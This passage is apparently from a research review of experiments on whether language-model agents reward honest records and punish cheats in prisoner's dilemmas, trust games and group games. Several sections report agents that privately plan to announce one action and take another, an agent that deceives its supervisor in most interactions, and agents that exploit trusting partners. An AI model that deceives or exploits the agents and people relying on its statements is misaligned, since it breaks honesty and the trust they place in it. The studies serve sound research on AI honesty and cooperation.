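If these figures are right, the reasoning models must punish bad records to some extent and the chat models must reward good ones, but the no-record rates are very uncertain. With ten control trials per model, they rest on at most 30 decisions for the reasoning models and 20 for the chat models. Given sampling error, the true rate could be from about 0.42 to 0.75 for the reasoning models and from 0.08 to 0.42 for the chat models. If both were 0.42, there would no longer be evidence of a definite penalty in one group and a definite reward in the other. The control trials were also all anonymous, while the gradient combines anonymous and public trials. The experiment therefore establishes a gradient but doesn't show how much of it is reward.

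### Whether the gradient would make honesty pay

In the donation game with a discount factor (δ) of 0.8, the threshold is 0.25 for a gift worth five times its cost and 0.625 for a gift worth twice its cost. Both of Jung and colleagues' gradients are between these thresholds. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhu and colleagues use, the thresholds fall to about 0.20 and 0.51, and the reasoning models' gradient is just above the higher one.

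These thresholds don't apply directly to Jung and colleagues' game, where cooperating costs 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. But we can compare what an honest agent and a cheat would earn in it. Suppose the honest agent always cooperates, the cheat always defects, and both meet a long series of strangers who respond to scores as these models did. Let *H* be the rate at which strangers cooperate with high scorers and *L* the rate at which they cooperate with low scorers. The honest agent earns 3 points when its partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, or 3*H* per round on average. The cheat earns 5 when its partner cooperates and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*L*. As *H* is *L* plus the gradient *g*, honesty pays better when

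*g* > (1 + *L*) / 3

With the reasoning models' gradient of 0.532, this holds whenever *L* is below about 0.60. *L* can't be higher than 0.468, because *H* would then exceed 1, so the honest agent always earns more among strangers like these, by between 0.13 and 0.60 points a round. With the chat models' gradient of 0.372, it earns more only if *L* is below about 0.12, meaning that the models cooperate with almost nobody who has a bad score.

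This is encouraging for honest agents that deal with reasoning models, but the calculation depends on answers to isolated prompts carrying over to a long series of encounters, which may not happen. Tewolde and colleagues found that public records were much less effective at promoting cooperation than repeated play with the same partner.

Comparing an honest agent with one that always cheats also makes honesty look safer than it is. An agent that defects in every fifth round still has a score of +3 over its last five moves. If strangers treat all scores from +3 to +5 alike, this agent earns 3.2*H* + 0.2 per round, which is more than the honest agent's 3*H*. This can happen even if strangers treat high scorers much better than low scorers. To deter occasional cheating, they must also treat a perfect record better than a nearly perfect one.

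### Perfect records and anonymous moves

When their moves were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a score of +5 than against one with +4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so can't hurt the model's own reputation.

The payoffs may explain this. A stranger with a perfect record will probably cooperate, and defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A model that treats the record purely as a forecast therefore has more to gain by cheating the honest stranger. In a trust game, the same forecast would favour the honest party, so a good record could help an agent seeking investment but hurt one that can be exploited.

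The evidence for this reversal is thin. The 1,000 trials come to about 91 per score, and only about 45 of those are anonymous. The two strangers also differ in the length of their histories as well as their scores. Under the paper's scoring rule, five moves always add up to an odd number, so a stranger with +4 must have made more or fewer moves than one with five straight cooperations.

Being observed raised the reasoning models' cooperation by 12 percentage points and the chat models' by 4. The reasoning models cooperated more at most of the scores when observed, but the chat models sometimes cooperated more when their moves were anonymous. In both groups, the stranger's record affected cooperation far more than the prospect of acquiring a record did.

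The theory suggests the reverse for a self-interested agent, which should defect against everyone when its move is anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated in 60% of the control trials, all of which were anonymous. They seem to have followed a habit or norm about whom to cooperate with, rather than calculating what they would gain from a good reputation.

### What the prompt gives away

Alternatively, the models may have been responding to the test itself. The prompt names the prisoner's dilemma and shows the stranger's score next to the moves that produced it. In the public trials, it also states that cooperating earns +1 and defecting −1. A model could easily infer that the question is about reputation and give the answer that seems expected.

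Work on a different cue suggests that this is a real risk. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was to them. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B defected when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but cooperated in at least some trials when told that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. Mentioning a score can therefore change a model's move even if the score contains no information.

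Any effect of merely mentioning a score matters more for the reward and the penalty than for the gradient. In Jung and colleagues' test, high and low scorers both come with a score, so the effect would largely cancel out when we compare them with each other, but not when we compare either with the control trials, which have no score. The gradient could still reflect a model's guess about what the experimenters wanted. A prompt that buries the record among other details of a business deal would test that better.

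### Newer models

Jung and colleagues' models are far smaller than those companies would use for a purchasing agent in late 2026. Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that at least the no-record rates don't carry over to the larger models. With no mention of similarity, eight of their nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, defected essentially every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o. The other eight have no room to penalize a bad record by cooperating less, so any response to records in this game would have to be a reward for a good one.

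Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested six more recent models and included a usable no-record baseline. The test is a series of games rather than a single prompt, but Chen controlled one partner's record by scripting its behaviour. Three agents run on the model under test, and a fourth follows the script. Each agent knows one part of a password, and the team escapes only if someone volunteers the full password correctly. An agent can pay a coin to check another agent's part. A volunteer who gets the password wrong dies, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. An agent that checks its partner less shows more trust in it.

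Chen reports how many checks the agents made per game and what share of them targeted the scripted partner. Multiplying the two gives a rough number of checks on that partner:

| Checks on the partner per game | No history | Always reliable | Failed in the first game, reliable since |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **GPT-5.1** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
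| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The two Claude models rewarded a reliable partner by checking it much less than a partner with no history, which they checked more than once a game. Even a partner that had failed once got fewer checks than a stranger, because it had been reliable since. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly checked strangers, so a good record could do little to reduce their checks. They penalized one early failure with several times as many checks. GPT-5.4 mini also tended to penalize failure, but less clearly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking everyone.

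Leading models from the same period differ in whether they mainly reward or mainly penalise, and much of the difference comes from how they treat strangers. The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for the one that failed. The record also shows whether the partner answered correctly, which reflects competence more than honesty. An agent that stops checking a reliable partner saves its own coins, so sensible forecasting can explain the behaviour without reciprocity.

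Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, provide some evidence on whether models do more than forecast. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about the users of AI assistants. Some copies read that users mostly want to help others, and some read that users mostly want to exploit others. Each copy then played the investor in a trust game, where it had $10 and any amount it sent was tripled. The prompt showed no record, or three or ten past exchanges in which the other player had been either generous or exploitative.

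A generous record raised the amount sent by both sets of copies. After three exploitative exchanges, both sent nothing. After ten, the copies with the kinder view of users sent $4.30, while the others still sent almost nothing. It's hard to see why ten exploitative exchanges should reduce the amount sent less than three do, and anyone who claims these models weigh evidence carefully has to explain it.

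Kumar and colleagues then replaced the other player's decision with a random device that had the same record of returns. An investor who cares only about the likely return should treat the two alike. After ten exploitative exchanges, the copies with the darker view of users sent $7.20 when the device set the return and $0.08 when a person did, so their response to a bad record depended heavily on whether someone had chosen to behave badly. The amounts sent by the copies with the kinder view differed much less between the two cases, at $5.40 and $4.30 respectively.

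A good record also earned some players less than others. After ten generous exchanges, the copies with the darker view sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a person described as a user of AI assistants. The copies with the kinder view sent about $8.60 to either. Both sets of copies expected to get back about $15 if they sent such a user the full $10, so the copies with the darker view held money back from someone they expected to repay it. Even an accurate good record may therefore not overcome what a model has learned about the record holder's group. These copies are specially trained versions of a mid-sized model, so they show how training can change a model's use of records, not how commercial models use them now.

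### Records of lying

The records in these tests contain refusals, defections, wrong answers and money kept, but no false statements. The tests therefore leave open whether a model would treat a known liar differently from someone who was merely ungenerous. A single-prompt test could easily check this by keeping the stranger's moves the same and varying only whether the stranger had promised beforehand to cooperate.

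*LH-Deception* (2025) comes closer to the question by simulating long working relationships. One agent carries out a series of tasks, a second supervises it, and an auditor flags interactions in which the first was deceptive. Supervisors placed less trust in agents that deceived more. Gemini 2.5 Pro deceived relatively little and earned high trust, while a version of DeepSeek V3 was deceptive in about 80% of interactions and received strongly negative trust scores.

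But nobody varied the deception while holding everything else fixed. A model that deceives more often may also do worse work, and the supervisor may have been reacting to the work. The outcome was also the supervisor's level of trust, rather than a decision that required the supervisor to give something up. To show that lying itself lowers trust, an experiment would have to give supervisors the same work from two agents and reveal that one of them had lied about it.

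## Repeated dealings with the same partners

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each sees firsthand how the other behaves. A buyer that returns to the same supplier doesn't need reviews or a public score, and it can respond to a bad delivery by ordering less next time. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing one partner's cooperation is enough to deter defection when the chance of another round is at least one half. The threat works only if the partner notices bad treatment and responds to it.

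### Repeated trust games

The early evidence comes from trust games. In the one used by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, the investor has $10 and whatever it sends is tripled. GPT-4, playing 53 invented characters, sent an average of $6.90 in a single round, while people in an earlier experiment sent $6.00. In a second version, where the recipient couldn't return anything, people sent $3.60 and GPT-4 sent $6.30. The prospect of a return therefore added $2.40 to what people sent and $0.60 to what GPT-4 sent.

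Xie and colleagues then had 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 agents play the game repeatedly, and looked for three patterns that are common among human pairs:

| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **The trustee usually returns more than the investor sent** | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| **The share returned stays stable until the last round** | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
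| **The amounts don't fluctuate often** | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

These patterns mostly measure how steady the exchange is. A pair in which the investor always sends $5 and the trustee always returns $7 would show all three, even though neither player adjusts to anything. Both players also ran on the same model, and no trustee was scripted to keep the money. The results show that GPT-4 could keep up a stable exchange, but not what it would do if its partner cheated.

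*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated play. The sender has 12 points and can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the receiver gets three times the amount sent. The receiver also starts with 12 points and can return any part of its total. Each pair plays one round, six rounds, or up to six rounds with a die roll after each. In the die version, rolling a six ends the game, so it lasts four rounds on average.

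ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more points in the first round of the six-round game than in the one-round game, as expected if a longer relationship makes trust more worthwhile. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, did not. In the one-round game, the models trusted the receiver about as much as people did. They differed more from people in how much they returned and in how they played over several rounds. ChatGPT-4 was the most generous, sending and returning more than people did unless its prompt told it to be selfish.

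Ou and colleagues describe the models' reactions to the other player's last move as "random rather than stable", though the reactions improved somewhat when ChatGPT-4 had instructions to play a selfish or an unselfish character. Those instructions affected the amounts more than did the choice of model or the type of game, including whether the two players would meet again.

These results are weak evidence about agents that deal with separate partners. Ou and colleagues typed their prompts into the public chatbots between November 2023 and January 2024, and each query had the model play five repeated games against itself. Because the model wrote both players' moves, no query tested how it responds to another player's behavior. The human comparison group was 82 women from a testosterone study, so small differences between the models and people may not mean much.

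### Generous and extortionate partners

A better test controls what the partner does. In Jung and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, each model played 50 games against each of four programs. Each game lasted exactly 30 rounds, and the model was told to maximise its total score. The payoffs were the same as in their single-round test. Both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0.

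The programs follow zero-determinant strategies, which set the probability of cooperating based on both players' moves in the previous round. The generous programs start by cooperating and always cooperate after the model does. The extortionate ones start by defecting, never cooperate after the model defects, and sometimes defect even after it cooperates. In the table, a range means the probability also depends on the program's own last move. The last two columns give the model's long-run points per round, calculated from these probabilities.

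| Partner | Cooperates after the model cooperates | Cooperates after the model defects | Points if the model always cooperates | Points if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongly extortionate** | 54–69% | 0% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| **Mildly extortionate** | 79–86% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| **Mildly generous** | 100% | 8–15% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| **Strongly generous** | 100% | 18–36% | 3.0 | 2.2 |

A model that always cooperates earns more than one that always defects, whichever partner it has. But the strongly extortionate program earns about 3.7 points a round against it, nearly twice what the model earns. If the model refuses to cooperate, it earns 0.9 points a round less, and the program earns 2.7 less.

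Jung and colleagues measured how much each model distinguished between partners by subtracting its cooperation rate with extortionate partners from its rate with generous ones. To measure retaliation, they compared how often the model cooperated after both players had cooperated with how often it cooperated after only its partner had defected.

| Model | Generous minus extortionate partners | Drop in cooperation after a betrayal |
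|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (7B)** | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| ***Average of reasoning models*** | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| ***Average of chat models*** | −0.03 | −0.07 |

The difference between the two averages is mostly due to Qwen and DeepSeek, since Olmo was no better than Gemma at telling partners apart. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

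Jung and colleagues call the chat models' behavior passive compliance and warn that others can exploit it. The payoffs make this less clearly a failure, because a model told to maximise its own total should cooperate with an extortioner if that earns it more than defecting. Llama also cooperated less often with a partner that always returns cooperation, which makes less sense.

When reasoning models faced extortionate programs, both sides tended to score about 1 point a round. With generous programs, both often scored about 3. Partners therefore did better by treating these models fairly, because the models gave up points of their own to punish unfair play. Partners playing Llama did not have this incentive.

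Every partner was either generous or extortionate, so these differences could reflect rewards for generosity, penalties for extortion, or both. To separate the two, the models would also have to play a partner whose moves were uninformative, such as one that cooperated at random half the time.

### Reasoning one round at a time

Qwen nearly always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but it often failed to establish or keep cooperation with generous partners in the first place. Its written reasoning suggests why. In round 3 of one game, it let *p* stand for the chance that its partner would cooperate and worked out what each move would earn:

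- cooperating earns 3*p*
- defecting earns 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1

If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, defecting earns an expected 4*p* + 1 points and cooperating earns 3*p*. Qwen defected because the first amount is larger for any *p*. In round 14, it estimated from the history that its partner cooperated about half the time, calculated that defecting would earn an expected 3 points and cooperating 1.5, and defected again.

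The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it treats *p* as fixed even though the partner's next move depends on Qwen's own. A model that has been cooperating with the strongly generous partner gains 2 points by defecting once. The partner then has an 18% chance of cooperating instead of 100%, so a model that goes back to cooperating can expect about 0.55 points in the next round instead of 3. That loss of about 2.45 points is larger than the gain. Qwen used its partner's record to forecast the next move, but a forecast alone can't justify cooperating in this game.

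Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total score. With the reminder, the difference between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners rose from +0.53 to +0.80. Qwen must therefore have cooperated with generous partners in at least 80% of rounds and with extortionate ones in at most 20%. Qwen was the only reasoning model to get the reminder, so the right baseline is its own +0.53 rather than the reasoning models' average of +0.29.

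Qwen improved because the reminder kept its cooperation with generous partners high. Its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. Llama, the only chat model given the reminder, hardly changed, going from −0.12 to −0.10.

The reminder gave Qwen no new information, since the prompt already included the number of rounds and the instruction to get the highest total. It may have led Qwen to calculate better, or it may have been a hint that the experimenters wanted cooperation. Testing the reminder with a partner that always cooperates would help separate these explanations. Defecting against that partner earns 5 points every round, so a model should defect more if the reminder makes it consider its total, and cooperate if it is following the hint.

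### Retaliation and forgiveness

Qwen's cooperation rate fell by 0.93 after a betrayal, so it cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% of the time after its partner betrayed it. With the reminder, the drop was almost the same, at 0.91. Retaliating this quickly protects an agent against cheats, but one mistake can then end a good relationship unless the agent is willing to resume cooperating.

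*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad experience in the games from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues). Two such agents would have trouble cooperating for long if they sometimes defected by accident. If each did so 5% of the time, only about 36% of pairs would get through ten rounds without a mistake, and the rest would have stopped cooperating for good.

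Some newer models are more forgiving. In Chen's password games, the two Claude models placed more trust in a partner that had failed once but been reliable since than in a stranger. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

Jung and colleagues also tested the effect of forgiving partners. They put five copies of a model in a group, and every pair played a ten-round match in each episode. In some groups, two of the five were told to cooperate by default, answer a defection only mildly and briefly, and then try to restore cooperation. Each of the three ordinary agents therefore had two forgiving partners and two ordinary ones. The table shows how much the ordinary agents' cooperation changed compared with groups without forgiving members.

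| Model | Change in ordinary agents' cooperation |
|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | +14 points |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (7B)** | +12 points |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | +1 point |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | −9 points |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | −12 points |

Qwen and DeepSeek, which had distinguished most clearly between scripted partners, cooperated more when they had more forgiving partners, while Gemma and Llama cooperated less. These results combine an agent's moves toward all its partners, so they don't show whether Qwen cooperated more with the forgiving ones than with the others. The agents also saw anonymous records of earlier matches, which may have affected how they treated all their partners.

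Agents instructed to forgive cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups of only forgiving agents, by 4 points for Qwen and 24 for Gemma. They seem to have retaliated against ordinary agents despite their instructions, or at least to have withdrawn some cooperation for longer than a round.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

None of the games so far lets players make promises. Shi and colleagues add them. Five agents play ten rounds together, and each round has four steps:

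1. Each agent writes a private plan, with the action it intends to take and what it will tell the others.
2. The agents announce their intended actions in turn, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. Having heard all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its real action.
4. Everyone sees what the others announced, did and earned. Each agent then writes a short assessment of every other agent and rates it from 1 (certain to defect or lie) to 5 (reliably keeps its word).

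The ratings and assessments are in the prompt when the agent plans the next round, so it can act on them. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games. The table shows how often each model did something other than what it had announced when all five agents ran on that model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma:** five diners split the bill equally, whatever each orders | 97% | 27% | 98% |
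| **El Farol bar:** going out pays only if fewer than half the group go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Tragedy of the commons:** the lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma:** someone must give up a point or everyone loses five | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| **Public goods:** contributions to a pool grow by half and everyone shares them | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| **Weakest link:** the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

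Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude never broke its word in the weakest-link game, where everyone does best by making the same high effort, but broke it in most rounds of the volunteer's dilemma. Llama almost always kept its word in the fishing game and hardly ever did in the bar game. An agent's record of truthfulness in one kind of deal may therefore be of little use in predicting how it will behave in another.

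In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had usually planned the deception privately in advance. More than 90% of the broken announcements by GPT and Llama in the diner's dilemma contradicted what the agent had already planned to do. But in the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT's broken announcements were planned, so it mostly seems to have changed its mind after hearing what the others said.

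The setup may encourage lying. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which could suggest to the model that the answers may differ. According to Shi and colleagues, Poje and colleagues found in 2024 that private deliberation itself increases strategic deception.

A broken announcement can also be harmless or even kind. In the diner's dilemma, a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains 3.8 points and lowers each other diner's score by 1.2. Each of the five earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. The GPT agents cheated by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one almost every time. They broke their word as often as the GPT agents did, but earned 2.99 points each instead of 2.00.

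### What the trust ratings follow

Agents' ratings of one another reflected how often they broke their announcements. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, the correlation between the average rating and the share of broken announcements was about −0.87. Claude agents that never lied in the weakest-link game rated one another 4.99 out of 5 on average, while GPT agents in the diner's dilemma averaged 1.17.

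The ratings correlated much more closely with honesty than with good treatment. The Llama diners rated one another only 1.07, even though nearly all of them ordered the dish that benefits the group. In this game at least, agents were marked down as much for treating others better than expected as for treating them worse.

Agents' ratings of one another can change even when their treatment of one another doesn't. Shi and colleagues describe groups of Claude and GPT diners that began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their ratings of one another had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. But they kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2 points each, so honesty improved their ratings without earning them more points.

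This account fits a lone GPT agent among four Claude agents better than the reverse. With one Claude among four GPTs, the GPT agents still broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds, and ratings in the second half of the game averaged only about 2 to 3. Orders stayed the same in that group too.

In the public goods game, honesty and cooperation rose together for one model but not for another. An agent can contribute up to 5 tokens, and we can calculate the average contribution from the payoffs.

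| Model | Broken announcements, first and last round | Average contribution, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% → 8% | 0.0 → 2.1 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 97% → 5% | 0.2 → 0.1 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 89% → 90% | 2.0 → 0.4 |

The Claude agents at first promised contributions that none of them made. As they became more truthful, their ratings of one another rose from 1.00 to 4.19 and they contributed more. This is consistent with trust leading to cooperation, but it doesn't show that the ratings caused the increase in contributions. The GPT agents became just as truthful, but mainly by admitting that they would contribute almost nothing, so honest announcements alone did not lead to cooperation.

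Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the ratings affect agents' actions, which would require running the games with the ratings removed or altered. An agent's prompt contains both the rating and a description of what the other agent did, so the model could ignore the rating and respond only to the described conduct. So far, the evidence that models give liars lower ratings is much stronger than the evidence that they then treat those liars differently.

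### Whether a liar loses anything

The groups that mix two models come closest to showing what happens to an individual liar. In the groups shown in the table, a single agent plays the diner's dilemma with four agents that run on another model, and the single agent announces its order last.

| Lone agent and its group | Lone agent's broken announcements | Others' trust in it, first and second half | Lone agent's points per round | Others' points per round |
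|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT among Llamas** | 51% | 2.6 → 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| **Claude among Llamas** | 15% | 2.9 → 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| **Llama among GPTs** | 71% | 2.4 → 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| **Llama among Claudes** | 67% | 2.4 → 2.5 | −0.1 | 2.7 |

The GPT agent misled the Llamas in half the rounds and still earned close to 6.8 points, the most possible in this game. Its payoff implies that it ordered the expensive dish almost every time, while the Llamas ordered the cheap one in about 90% of rounds. The Llamas' trust in it still rose. Claude lied much less but exploited the Llamas almost as much, and they came to trust it even more.

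In the games where the GPT agent announced first, it treated the Llamas far better, ordering the cheap dish in about two-thirds of rounds. But it broke 68% of its announcements, and the Llamas rated it between 1.4 and 1.7. These agents can apparently trust a partner that is honest about defecting more than one that cooperates more often but breaks its word.

These results don't show that lying is safe in general, because agents in the diner's dilemma can't punish one diner alone. A Llama that switched to the expensive dish would have taken 1.2 points from each honest diner as well as from the liar. If it held back to avoid hurting the others, it wasn't acting out of self-interest, because switching would have gained it 3.8 points.

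Shi and colleagues attribute the unequal payoffs to how the models interpret announcements. They argue that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own order to it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. The results partly support this. A lone Llama ordered the cheap dish in 31% to 58% of rounds when grouped with GPT or Claude agents, compared with about 99% among other Llamas, so its orders did depend on which models it was playing with. But the payoff gap appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others would order, so Llama must have been responding mostly to what the others said or how they said it. The gap also persisted over the ten rounds, when it should have narrowed if the experience of being cheated had mattered much.

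The explanation also fits poorly with the groups of five Llamas, which announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Agents that took one another's announcements as commitments wouldn't do that. The explanation doesn't account for the groups of two Llamas and three GPTs either, in which the Llamas earned 4.38 points and the GPTs 1.53. Those payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, though it never did so in all-GPT groups. A buyer couldn't have used a GPT agent's record with other GPTs to predict how that agent would treat it.

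## Groups with changing partners and public records

When partners change every round, the victim of a cheat usually can't retaliate, so punishment depends on later partners who see the cheat's record and act on what it did to someone else. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models do this in their CoopEval benchmark, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also tested the same models in the same games with a fixed partner, with a mediator and with binding contracts, which lets us compare public records with other ways of sustaining cooperation.

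### Six models and four games

The six configurations are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and two further games:

- **Public goods game:** Three players each keep or contribute 1 point. Contributions grow by half and all three players share them equally, so a contributor loses half a point and the other two gain half a point each.
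- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise both earn the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting a rival by 1 pays until both prices reach 2.

In the versions with public records, agents get new partners at random each round. They see up to three rounds of history, and the prompt gives an 80% chance that another round will follow. One version shows first-order records, and the other adds the earlier history of the partner's own partners. Each combination ran three times.

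### What a record looks like

One of the sample prompts comes from round 11 of a prisoner's dilemma. The agent is about to play Agent 10, whose record contains these three rounds:

| Round | Agent 10's move | Agent 10's points | Partner | Partner's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | A0 | 2 | The deciding agent | A0 |
| **9** | A0 | 2 | Agent 9 | A0 |
| **8** | A1 | 3 | Agent 9 | A0 |

A0 is cooperation and A1 is defection. The agent has to work out from the payoffs that Agent 10 exploited Agent 9 in round 8 and has cooperated since, then decide whether that counts as a good record. The prompt gives no score or verdict, whereas Jung and colleagues showed a public score next to the moves it was based on.

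The agent also sees its own record, including a defection in round 9 against Agent 6. The higher-order version adds that Agent 6 had defected the round before, so the agent may have had a good reason to defect. This extra information makes the prompt much harder to read. The sample's 14 lines of history describe only six encounters, because the same encounter appears again under each player's history. The meeting between Agents 9 and 10 in round 8 appears four times.

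The deciding agent had also played Agent 10 in the previous round. Random matching allows such repeats, so some apparent responses to reputation may be responses to the agent's own experience. The records are also complete and accurate, unlike the messages agents write about one another in Zhu and colleagues' study.

### How much cooperation records produced

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the published payoffs.

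| | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| **First-order records** | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| **Higher-order records** | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| **Same partner throughout** | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
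| **Contract** | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

In single games with no mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. First-order records raised the average from 0.07 to 0.32, a little over half the average with a fixed partner. The effect varied widely between games, with records helping a great deal in the trust game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma.

Higher-order information lowered the average to 0.23, although in theory it makes the threat of punishment credible. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information, or the way they presented it, did more harm than good. But nearly two-thirds of the drop comes from the trust game. They also ran the prisoner's dilemma with four other combinations of history length and continuation probability. Across all five, agents averaged 1.44 points with either kind of record, so there is no sign of harm in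 that game.

### Why the trust game does best

Of the four games, the trust game is closest to a sale, because the investor puts in money and relies on the trustee for a return. Its score is high partly because of how the payoffs add up. Together, the two players earn 20 points if the investor adds the extra $4 and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the trustee does. The score of 0.67 therefore means investors added the money about 67% of the time, and does not directly measure how often trustees shared.

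Investors also have an easier decision. They only have to predict from the record whether the trustee will share, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma has no reason to cooperate unless it considers how its own record will benefit it later.

Results from a fifth game, the stag hunt, support this explanation. Tewolde and colleagues ran it as a check. In this game, a player that expects its partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too. Agents averaged 4.96 out of 5 points with first-order records, 4.79 with a fixed partner and 3.67 with no mechanism. Records, or perhaps just knowing that the game would continue, were enough for nearly full cooperation when nobody was tempted to cheat.

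The strength of the long-term incentives doesn't explain the ranking of the games. Suppose everyone is cooperating, and one player's defection would lead later partners to defect against it for the three rounds in which the defection stays visible. With later rounds discounted at 0.8, the player would gain and lose the following amounts:

| | Gain from one defection | Loss over the next three rounds | Score with first-order records |
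|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game (trustee)** | 10 | 11.7 | 0.67 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1.95 | 0.41 |
| **Public goods** | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 1 | 5.9 | 0.04 |

By this measure, cooperation should be easiest to sustain in the traveller's dilemma, where it hardly occurred.

In groups with changing partners, the models other than Gemini undercut or free-rode 50% to 100% of the time in round one of the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, before any records existed. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in round one of these games even with a fixed partner. Many agents therefore began round two with a bad record, which left few agents with good records to reward.

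In the public goods game, an agent can't withhold its contribution from one partner without also hurting the other. If 30% of agents have bad records, only about half of all agents will have two good partners. Wei and colleagues found that under the best norms, agents withhold when even one partner is bad, so a small number of free riders can stop cooperation in many groups.

### How agents treated cooperators, defectors and strangers

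Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They defected less often against partners who had just cooperated, but still more often than against partners with no history. Taken at face value, these results mean that agents heavily penalized a bad record and also penalized a good one, though less, instead of rewarding it.

But partners had no history only in round one, so a general decline in cooperation could make the reward look negative even if agents favoured good records. The following invented rates show how:

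| | Partner with no history | Partner who just cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Round one** | 80% | Does not occur |
| **Round six** | 30%, if there were any | 50% |

The reward is −30 percentage points if the 50% is compared with the 80% from round one, but +20 points if the comparison is made within round six. The experiment can't show which comparison is right because no agent without a history joined after round one. Adding a few newcomers partway through would show this.

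A partner who cooperated in the last round may have defected in the two before it, as Agent 10 did in round 8. If every agent cooperated at random 41% of the time, only 17% of partners who had just cooperated would have cooperated in all three rounds. Agents may have cooperated readily with partners who had three cooperative rounds and been wary of the rest, but an average over everyone who had just cooperated would not show this difference.

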